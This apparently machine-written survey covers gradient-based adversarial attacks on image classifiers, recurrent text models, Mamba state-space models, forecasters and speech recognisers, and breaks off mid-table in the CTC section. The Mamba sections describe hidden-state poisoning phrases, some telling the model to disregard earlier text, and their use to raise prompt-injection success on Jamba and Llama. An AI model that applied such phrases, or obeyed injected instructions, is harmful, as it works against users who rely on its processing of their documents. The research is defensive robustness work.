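# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on recurrent sequence models and object detectors, and on the visual classifiers used in advertising

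## How gradient attacks work, and what recurrent models and object detectors are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). A neural network labelled the original correctly, but after a change too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. Spammers had already used a similar trick, adding characters to their emails to get past filters (Yuan, He and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The name dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make such an image from every picture, on every network they tried.

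Most of the early work was on image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Recurrent networks read or write sequences, and object detectors return many labelled boxes per picture, so an attacker has to rework the method for each, although the underlying calculus is the same.

A network computes its output from its input in a series of arithmetic steps, and the adjustable numbers in those steps are its weights. Training uses a loss, a single number that is large when the output is wrong. The training program calculates how fast the loss changes with each weight, using the chain rule. These rates together form the gradient, and the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a gradient attack, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input instead. The resulting input gradient shows whether brightening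 each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.

These derivatives depend on every layer, so the attacker needs the model's architecture and weights to compute them. An attacker who has both has white-box access, while one who sees only the outputs has black-box access. Yuan and colleagues also count the training data as white-box knowledge, though computing the gradient doesn't require it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack must produce a specific output that the attacker chose, which is harder unless there are only two classes and therefore only one wrong answer.

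Defining a "slight" change requires a measure of its size. Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and δ is the difference between them. The greatest change to any pixel is ‖δ‖∞. The Euclidean size, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These two measures can give very different results. In a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a greatest change of 0.01 and a Euclidean size of 1. Turning one black pixel white also gives a Euclidean size of 1, but a greatest change of 1. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker allows on the chosen measure. Carlini and Wagner, who use both measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

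### Three ways to find the change

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so nearly every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. That step is a quarter of the brightness range, so the change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

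A single large step relies on the gradient at the starting point holding good all the way to the edge of the budget. Often it doesn't. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. If the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat the sign attack as the one-step case of this procedure. To test whether the starting point matters, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points inside the budget for five images from each of two datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an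 attacker using only gradients will not do much better than this procedure.

The extra steps matter most against a model that someone has tried to harden. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The one-step sign attack cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%, and a twenty-step attack cut it to 45.8%, so testing with the sign attack alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten points.

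Both of these methods fix the budget and look for the most damage. The penalty form fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change that does it. Szegedy and colleagues used a version in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner turned it into the form that later attackers borrowed:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the distortion. The second, f, is a loss that drops to zero or below once the model gives the target output, and c sets how much f counts relative to the distortion. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image unchanged, while too large a value makes it reach the target with more distortion than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, though less efficiently, so Carlini and Wagner search by bisection for the smallest c that succeeds. To keep pixels in range, they write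 each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, which can take any value.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. They chose a margin loss, which is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the raw score of the target. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, performed worst. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply farther away, so no single value of c suits the whole search. With the margin loss, their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

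### Why small changes add up

Changing each pixel by 1% can have a large effect on a model's output because the effects of many small changes add up. The arithmetic is easiest for a linear scorer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Moving every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises each product by only 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes raise the score by 1.0. With 100 inputs, the score would rise by only 0.01. In general, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the score grows by εmn, where ε is the budget, m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs, while the greatest change to any input stays at ε however large n becomes.

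Random noise lacks this property because its contributions mostly cancel. If each of the 10,000 inputs moved by 0.01 in a random direction, the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attack produces. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same gap on real networks. The networks still classified digits correctly about half the time under so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

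Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because their designers favour nearly linear parts that are easy to train. This claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the separate linear pieces that a network's function passes through along a given line, and found more along the attack direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner had earlier measured the target's raw score on the way from an original image to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be right, because a function can bend slightly many times and still be nearly linear. The linear argument is probably best taken as an explanation of why high-dimensional inputs are so exposed, not as an exact account of any particular network.

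### Transfer

An adversarial example computed on one model sometimes fools another, which is called transfer. Transfer can let an attacker fool a model they cannot inspect by computing the example on a surrogate, a model whose gradients are available, and sending it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues published the first table of such results. Examples from a network with 200 units in each hidden layer produced 20.3% errors on a network with 100, while examples from the smaller network produced 6.6% errors on the larger one.

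A stronger white-box attack can transfer worse. In a 2026 review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran over a hundred attacks under one set of conditions, with ResNet-50, a common image classifier, as the usual surrogate and a budget of 16/255 per pixel. These are the success rates, in per cent, for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
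|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign attack | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| OPS, built for transfer | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

VGG-16 is another convolutional network, while ViT is a transformer, which has a different architecture. The ten-step attack overfits to peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share. OPS avoids most of this problem by averaging gradients over many transformed and perturbed copies of the image. So a low transfer rate in an older paper may reflect the attack more than differences between the models.

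### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time, and carries along a state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In the notation of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, whose *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) brought gradient attacks to these models, a simple version looks like this:

hₜ = tanh(W_in · xₜ + W · hₜ₋₁ + b)

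The new state hₜ depends on the current element xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁, and the network uses the same weights at every step. It may give an output at each step, as a speech recogniser does, or a single output for the whole sequence, such as the sentiment of a film review. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a widely used variant, adds a memory cell and gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. The gates help the network retain information over long stretches and keep the gradient from shrinking towards zero as it passes back through many steps.

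An attacker can still compute gradients through the loop from state to state by unrolling it into one layer per time step and applying the chain rule as usual. Papernot and colleagues point out that the sign attack still works as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Sound is continuous, but text is made of discrete words, so an attacker cannot change a word by 0.01 the way they can brighten a pixel by 0.01.

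### Object detectors

A detector takes a picture and returns a list in which each entry has a rectangular bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. The usual benchmark is COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes and about seven labelled objects per image.

The standard measure of how well a predicted box matches the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The common requirement of an IoU of at least 0.5 is stricter than it sounds, since two identical squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of only one third. The original YOLO detector, from *You Only Look Once* (2015), also uses IoU in its training target for confidence, which is the probability that a box holds an object multiplied by the IoU between that box and the true one. The user sets a confidence threshold,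 and the detector reports only the boxes above it.

Most detectors propose several boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box in each group of overlapping boxes.

The standard accuracy score is mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, the detector's boxes are ranked by confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarizes precision across recall levels in one number, and mAP is the mean of that number over all classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Some papers count a box as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5. Others average the score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) describes as the stricter standard. Figures from different papers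 are therefore hard to compare, and *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) warns that even metrics with similar names can differ between software packages.

A two-stage object detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a small network that proposes boxes that may contain an object. The second stage classifies each of these proposals and adjusts its edges. It typically receives 300 proposals, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016). One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes for the whole image in one pass, without proposals. The first YOLO divided the image into a grid and used each cell to predict the objects centred in it.

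*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) later introduced the detection transformer, or DETR. DETR always returns a fixed number of predictions, far more than there are objects, and labels the spare ones "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction. This teaches the network not to produce duplicates, so NMS is unnecessary. The designs have since become less distinct, and the recent YOLO26 also supports end-to-end prediction.

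### Four questions for any attack

To use a gradient attack on a recurrent model or a detector, an attacker must first choose which loss to differentiate. The choice is obvious for a classifier but less so for a detector, which outputs scores and coordinates for every candidate box. The attacker may want to make boxes disappear, create them where there is nothing, or change their labels. For speech, the attacker can use the CTC loss, which sums over every way of aligning a text to the audio.

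A step in the pipeline blocks the gradient if it has no usable derivative, a problem Wiyatno and colleagues call "shattered gradients". Looking up a word in a dictionary is one such step. Another is NMS, which either keeps or discards each box, and a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change which boxes it keeps. The attacker has to differentiate something earlier in the pipeline or replace the blocking step with a smooth approximation.

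Attacks differ in what the attacker can change. An attacker who controls the whole image file can change every pixel slightly. One who uses a printed patch can set the patch's pixels freely but cannot change the rest of the scene, just as an advertiser controls the advertisement but not the page around it. An attacker who cannot prepare a separate change for each input needs a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many inputs.

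How well an attack transfers between two detectors depends on the models and on which of them it was computed on. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches that hide pedestrians. A patch computed on one version of YOLO succeeded against another version 87% of the time, but patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN. Patches computed on a detection transformer fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches computed on YOLO models fooled the transformer 16% to 62% of the time.

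## Recurrent networks that read text, from film reviews to Mamba

The chain rule can't be applied directly to a recurrent network, because the network's diagram contains a loop. The rule gives the derivative of an output with respect to an input by multiplying the derivatives along each path between them and adding the products. In an image classifier every path runs forward through the layers and ends, but a recurrent network's state feeds back into itself, so a path can go round the loop any number of times and there are infinitely many products to add.

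Papernot and colleagues got round this in 2016 by unrolling the network into one copy per time step, a technique that researchers had used in training since the late 1980s. If φ stands for one copy, the state after three words is

h₃ = φ(φ(φ(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

A 71-word review becomes a network 71 copies deep. It computes exactly what the loop computed, but every path through it now ends.

### The sequence Jacobian

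The unrolled network yields a table of sensitivities, the Jacobian. Its entry J[i, j] = ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which output step j changes with input step i. For the simple network of the previous section, with a single number as its state and the state itself as the output, the entry is

∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ = W_in(1 − hᵢ²) · W(1 − hᵢ₊₁²) · … · W(1 − hⱼ²)

Each step from i to j contributes a factor of 1 − tanh², the derivative of tanh. Entries with i later than j are zero, since an input can't affect an earlier output.

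A two-step example shows how an attack works. The network h = tanh(0.5 × previous h + x) starts at 0 and receives the inputs 0.5 and then −0.2. The first state is tanh(0.5) = 0.462, and the second is tanh(0.231 − 0.2) = 0.031. In this example, a final state above zero means "positive review". The derivative of the final state with respect to the second input is 1 − 0.031², or about 1.00. The derivative with respect to the first input passes through both steps, so it is 1.00 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.462²) = 0.39.

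Both derivatives are positive, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers both inputs by 0.1, to 0.4 and −0.3. The final state estimated from the gradients is 0.031 − 0.1 × (0.39 + 1.00) = −0.108. Running the network on these inputs gives −0.110, so the label flips.

In this example, an input's influence also fades with distance from the end. Each extra step multiplies the derivative by at most 0.5, so an input ten steps before the end changes the output at less than a thousandth of the rate of the last input. The gates of an LSTM slow this fading, so an attacker has usable gradients even for words far from the end.

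### Swapping words in film reviews

Unlike the input in the example, a word can't be changed by 0.1. The network looks up each word in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. The attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding, but not for the word itself. If the attacker moves an embedding slightly in the best direction, the result almost certainly falls between the embeddings of real words and matches no text that anyone could type.

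Papernot and colleagues therefore use the gradient only as a guide to which real word to substitute. Their dictionary D has 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The algorithm selects a word in the review, computes the derivative of the current class's score with respect to that word's embedding, and replaces the word with

argmin over z in D of ‖ sgn(xᵢ − z) − sgn(J[i, y]) ‖

Here xᵢ is the old embedding, z a candidate and y the current class. The best candidate shifts as many of the 128 coordinates as possible in the direction that lowers the current class's score. With three coordinates and derivative signs of (+, −, +), a good replacement would have lower first and third numbers than the old word and a higher second number. The algorithm then runs the classifier again and moves on to another word until the label changes. The published pseudocode doesn't specify an order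 for choosing the words.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on an LSTM they had trained to label reviews as positive or negative. The attack flipped the label of each of 2,000 reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

That result is less impressive because the network had trained on the 2,000 reviews. Before the attack, it labelled all of them correctly but only 78.21% of 500 reviews it had never seen, so it had overfitted its training set. How many words the attack would need on new reviews is unknown.

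The altered reviews may also mean something different to a human reader. In the published example, the attack replaces "I" with "Excellent" in the sentence "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the label changes to positive. A person would probably still read the sentence as a complaint, but would notice at once that something was wrong and would see a word of praise that the reviewer never wrote. The change to the panda photograph was invisible, so the new label was plainly an error, but an attacker who puts nine words of praise into a short review may have written a more positive review. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave grammar and meaning to later work.

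Their second experiment used a network that outputs a sequence. They generated 100 pairs of random sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step, and made each output step depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change one output step without changing the others, the attacker looks for inputs with a large Jacobian entry for that step and small entries for the rest. In the plotted example, the attack altered one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, mainly by changing the input at steps 4 and 6. These gaps of one and two steps match the delays built into the data, so the attack had used the Jacobian to pick the right inputs. But the only evidence is one plot, without a success rate or an average error, so it shows only that the method can work on a small artificial problem.

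### HotFlip and the size of the gradient

The word-swap rule uses the signs of the derivatives but ignores their sizes. A candidate word can therefore match nearly every sign and still have little effect, if it misses the few coordinates with the largest derivatives. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the sizes as well, and works mainly with characters instead of words.

HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot for every character in the alphabet, holding a 1 in the slot of the character that is there and 0 in the others. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one slot to the other. To first order, the change in the loss is

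∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where the two terms are the derivatives for the two slots. For a model that looks words up in an embedding table, the same formula comes to the gradient multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by the difference between the new embedding and the old one, then summed. A large derivative therefore counts for more than a small one, as it should.

A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single replacements. Testing each one would take 13,800 runs of the classifier, while HotFlip ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. The ranking is only an estimate, because the gradient is only reliable for small changes and replacing a character is a large one. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each change and uses a beam search, which keeps several promising sets of changes instead of committing to the best first move. It treats an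 insertion or a deletion as a series of replacements, since all the later characters in the word shift by one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics by passing their characters through a convolutional layer and then a two-layer LSTM. It was more capable than the film-review network, with an error rate of 8.27% on unseen stories. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of the test set using only character replacements. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, which also allowed insertions and deletions, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Changing one letter in "mood" made the classifier relabel a story about Soweto's centenary from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

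The attack could change a word only if the result was not in the vocabulary, so it produced typing errors rather than different words. This largely preserved the meaning for readers. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort 600 stories, half of them altered, median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones. A network that builds its word representations from characters lacks the readers' tolerance for typing errors. It produces a representation for any string, and an error can move that representation nearer to that of another word. The nearest neighbours of "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor".

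Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and they barred changes to common function words. Under those rules, with one or two replacements per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Papernot and colleagues had reached 100%, probably in large part because their attack could change a review's meaning. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the earlier attack changed nine words per review and the classifier in this test was convolutional, not recurrent.

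Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the news classifier on HotFlip's own examples. This cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary stories, to 7.65%. Training on random character changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%. The gradient therefore exposes weaknesses that random typing errors mostly miss, but training on HotFlip's examples still left the classifier vulnerable.

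### Attacking a sequence as it arrives

The backward pass through an unrolled network starts at the last step, so the attacker needs the whole input before changing any of it. This works for a stored review, but not for altering a live signal, such as a spoken command or the readings of a motion sensor.

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed that requirement by treating the network as a system to steer. The attacker picks a function V of the state that is low when the state is heading for the correct class and higher when it strays. At each step the perturbation is

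d = α · sign( ∇ₕV · ∇ₓf )

where α is the budget, f is the rule that updates the state, ∇ₓf is the effect of the current input on the state, and ∇ₕV is the effect of the state on V. Everything in the formula belongs to the present moment. The attacker needs the current input and the current state, and no future inputs, so the work per step is constant. Earlier perturbations count only through the state they have already produced.

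The drawback is that the rule may not account for how a change at one step affects later states. Suppose the network in the worked example had a weight of −0.5 on the previous state instead of 0.5, and the attacker again wanted a low final state. A rule that pushed the state down at every step would lower the first input, which would raise the final state. A better choice of V could correct for this, but the attacker has to find one. Deka and colleagues compared their rule with an optimal-control calculation that uses the whole sequence. They tested both on one signal, using a toy network that sorts sine waves by frequency and has two numbers in its state. The two perturbations changed sign at about the same point, and both produced the wrong class with over 94% confidence.

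They then fed handwritten digits to a recurrent network one row of pixels at a time. Accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% when each pixel could change by 0.05 of the brightness range, and to 29.76% at 0.1. At 0.3 it was 10.29%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Targeted attacks on a network that recognises activities from motion sensors had very uneven results. Deka and colleagues could turn "standing" into "sitting" every time and "sitting" into "standing" 97.73% of the time, but they almost never got the network to label any other activity "lying down". Even without an attack, the network confused sitting and standing fairly often. A small perturbation seems able to push the network's state over a nearby boundary but not a distant one.

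For text, Deka and colleagues used the perturbed embedding to choose among 20 replacements that fit the context according to the language model GPT-2. They published two altered film reviews but no success rate. One review's classification changed from negative to positive, with 97.88% confidence, but the review's opening line now called the film "really fantastic". They concede that some of the replacements make no sense, so better gradients did not solve the problem already seen with the film reviews of 2016.

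Their mathematical analysis has held up better. They derived an upper bound on how far a perturbation can move the network's state from its original trajectory. The bound is proportional to the input-to-state weights but depends exponentially on the state-to-state weights, because the network applies those again at every step. The state-to-state weights therefore matter more to an attacker, and this is also true of today's recurrent designs.

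### State-space models and the fixed-size state

Most language models are Transformers, which keep a representation of every earlier token (a word or part of a word) and consult all of them when producing the next one. The computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by returning to recurrence. Mamba, the best-known of them, updates its state like this:

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ, with Āₜ = exp(Δₜ A)

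The numbers in A are negative and Δₜ is positive, so each factor in Āₜ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of one part of the old state that the model keeps. Mamba computes Δₜ from the current token. If A is −1, a token that produces Δ = 0.1 preserves about 90% of the old value, and a token that produces Δ = 3 preserves about 5%. The model can therefore skip filler and clear old content to make room for important tokens. Whoever supplies the text also has some control over what the model retains.

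The state of a pure state-space model has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, and it is the model's only record of the earlier text. An attacker can therefore leave the evidence unchanged and add text after it that overwrites the state, whereas the attack on the film-review classifier had to alter the evidence so that it pointed to the wrong answer. The state-space model can't look back at the original passage as a Transformer can.

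Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, worked out when this should succeed. Suppose each token in an inserted phrase shrinks the old state by at least a factor ρ, and the last token adds a contribution of size m. After L tokens the remains of the old state have a size of at most ρᴸ‖h‖, which is smaller than m once

L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

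If the old state is 100 times the size of the new contribution and each token halves the old state, seven tokens are enough. If each token preserves 90% of it, 44 tokens are needed. The derivation is sound, but ordinary text also shrinks the old state, so any long enough passage would satisfy the inequality. Experiments are needed to show whether a short phrase can do real damage to a trained model.

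Le Mercier and colleagues built a test from the abstracts of 120 recent machine-learning papers, with one true and one false statement about each. The model reads an abstract, sometimes followed by a short inserted phrase, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and then judges the statements about the first abstract. They compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with Pythia, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data. The seven phrases were written by hand, which required no access to the model.

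On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 1, Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, and Pythia's did not fall. The percentage exaggerates the effect, because Mamba judged only 61.5% of the statements correctly without an attack, against 50% for guessing. Five of the phrases lowered that accuracy by between 5.0 and 8.1 percentage points, and the other two had no statistically significant effect. Pythia's score was so close to guessing that it could hardly fall, so Le Mercier and colleagues added a stronger Transformer, SmolLM3, which scored almost perfectly with and without the phrases. That makes it more likely that the architecture is responsible, although SmolLM3 had also been trained to follow instructions, and they knew of no comparable Mamba model that had.

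Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether Mamba lost accuracy because it was following instructions, since some of the phrases were instructions to disregard the earlier text. They compared a phrase about deleting that text with a nearly identical one about keeping it. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points with the first and 5.4 with the second. Most of the drop evidently came from the phrase's form rather than its meaning, which fits the overwriting explanation better than the instruction-following one.

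### From white-box access to a working attack

The same study includes an attack that has full access to the model but doesn't use gradients. A genetic algorithm mutated and recombined strings of tokens, keeping those that made the state in Mamba's first layer nearly the same whether or not the abstract came before them. It succeeded almost completely, but most of the resulting strings did less harm than the handwritten phrases. Overwriting the first layer isn't enough, apparently because a model with 64 layers retains information elsewhere. When the algorithm instead maximised the size of layer 29's output, where high values were associated with poor scores, it found a string more harmful than six of the seven handwritten ones. As with detectors, access to the model is of limited use until the attacker knows which quantity to optimise.

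Automatic searches also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In a later experiment, a language model proposed phrases and refined them according to the results. A fault in the evaluation code made 38 of the 146 phrases it tried on Mamba appear to reduce accuracy to almost nothing. The code was cutting the first letter off each answer, so "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues found the fault and excluded those phrases.

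In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) describes how a true gradient version would work. Because Δ depends smoothly on the token's embedding, an attacker can differentiate the largest factor in Āₜ with respect to the input and search for tokens that make it small. The attacker must then map the result back to real tokens, as with the film reviews. The idea is plausible, but the reported results are hard to believe. Bonetto reports that a 130-million-parameter Mamba scored 61.3% on school mathematics problems, while Le Mercier and colleagues found that a model twenty times larger struggled with true-or-false questions about a paragraph. The reported drop under attack, from 72.3% to 19.8% on a memory task, needs independent confirmation before it can count as evidence.

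Commercial models tend to combine recurrent layers with attention layers, and a few attention layers may be enough to recover information the recurrent state has lost. The handwritten phrases did not affect Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. One string from the genetic algorithm reduced Jamba to guessing, but the string contained a special end-of-document marker and had the same effect on Pythia, so this result is weak evidence about recurrence. Only one of the seven phrases harmed Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 layers of the newer Mamba-2 type and 6 attention layers. That phrase lowered its score from 0.892 to 0.683.

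Le Mercier and colleagues argue that hybrids are still exposed, because overwriting the state can assist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model processes. Adding a combination of disruptive prefixes to the hidden instruction raised the attack's success rate from 49.0% to 74.3% on Jamba and from 40.3% to 51.0% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a Transformer, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. One component of the combination, used alone, multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama. Another component made the attack less successful on the larger Llama, which lowered the combined result. The evidence that recurrence makes hybrids easier to attack is therefore weaker than it appears from the combined results.

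### Forecasters, where the gradient is available again

State-space models also predict numerical series such as electricity demand and traffic. These inputs are continuous, unlike words, so projected gradient descent works on them directly. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacked a state-space model called Spacetime. It predicted a customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the previous 84, with an average error of 6.53%.

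They limited the attack with a detector instead of the usual perturbation budget. The attacker steps along the gradient, increasing the forecast error, until the detector would flag the data, and then undoes the last step. This is arguably a more realistic limit than a fixed ε, since someone tampering with a meter is constrained by the chance of discovery, but it makes the results harder to compare. Anand and Pappas retrained the forecaster on attacks limited by two different detectors, and judged the version with a neural-network detector more robust because each unit of perturbation caused less error (0.35 against 0.46). But that detector let much larger perturbations through, so the total error under attack, which an electricity company would presumably care more about, was about twice as high (224.86 against 107.87).

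Their analysis of the model again shows the exponential effect of the loop. If the nonlinear parts are ignored, the forecast is a matrix H multiplied by the input, and the worst perturbation of size 1 causes an error equal to H's largest singular value. H contains powers of the matrices that carry the state from one step to the next. If such a matrix multiplies some part of the state by 1.05 at each step, a disturbance at the start of an 84-step input is 60 times larger by the end. With a factor of 0.95, it shrinks to about 1% of its size. A factor of exactly 1 would preserve everything in that part of the state, including the attacker's disturbance. Mamba's designers chose factors below 1, which prevents this kind of growth and also makes overwriting possible.

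Anand and Pappas also tried an attack that uses no gradient and no access to the forecaster. It multiplies all the recent readings by one number, chosen so that the expected forecast error stays just under the alarm threshold. If the true future values had a Euclidean size of 1,000 and the threshold were 400, the attacker would raise the readings by just under 40%. These are the mean absolute errors on three public datasets:

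| Series | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Scaling the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

The crude attack does more damage than the gradient attack on every dataset, although gradients are supposed to give an attacker the most power. The gradient attack may have stopped too early. The middle column shows that it had almost no effect on births, and on river flow the error was lower than with no attack. With small steps, a gradient attack can run out of iterations long before it reaches the alarm threshold, and on the electricity data the result depended heavily on the step size. The table is therefore better evidence that the forecaster is easy to disturb than that gradients are useless against it. Both attacks also require the true future values, which someone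 tampering with live data would have to guess.

### Detecting an overwritten state

If an inserted phrase changes the outputs of Mamba's internal layers, a defender can look for that change. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) proposed a detector that runs each document through a Mamba model before any other model processes it. The detector computes up to 409 numbers for each token from the layer outputs, and a set of decision trees uses them to classify the token as harmless or malicious. They tested it on 2,483 résumés, since job applicants have a motive to manipulate a model that screens résumés. Each résumé appeared in three versions: unaltered, with malicious phrases added, and with harmless phrases added in the same places.

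The detector reached an F1 score of 99.3% on whole documents when the test phrases had also appeared in training. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are malicious with the share of malicious documents that the detector flags. When whole groups of similar phrases were withheld from training, the average F1 score was 91.6%, and the score for the hardest group was 82%.

Even 82% overstates how well the detector would perform where malicious résumés are rarer, because a third of the test documents were malicious. The published figures for the malicious documents imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless résumés. If one résumé in a hundred contained an unfamiliar phrase of this kind, about eleven of every twelve flagged applicants would be innocent. The most common false alarms involved semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I", which are all common in résumés, so the proposal recommends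 that a person review whatever the detector flags.

All 15 malicious phrases were handwritten, with no attempt to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a phrase that overwrites the state but leaves the layer outputs looking normal. The decision trees would block the gradient because their output changes in jumps, but the attacker could replace them with a trained smooth surrogate. The evaluation did not include this kind of evasion or phrases found by gradient search.

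## A speech recogniser made to transcribe chosen phrases

An attacker can make small changes directly to sound, unlike text. The difficulty with speech is that a recogniser can output any sentence, whereas a film-review classifier chooses between two labels. Until 2018, the best targeted attack on a neural recogniser, called Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded like the words actually spoken. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) adapted their image attack to make a recogniser transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose.

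The attack targeted Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an LSTM recogniser. It divides each second of audio, which contains 16,000 samples, into 50 frames. A preprocessing step, the mel-frequency cepstrum, summarises the frequencies in each frame. The LSTM then gives each frame a probability for each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space and a "blank".

### How CTC scores a text

People speak at different speeds, so the training data doesn't show which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which is also used in networks that read printed text, works without this information. It turns a string of frame symbols into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. The string a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging. Every string that reduces to a given text is an alignment of that text, and the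 text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments.

Suppose a recording has two frames. The probability of "a" is 0.6 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the rest goes to the blank:

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | a |
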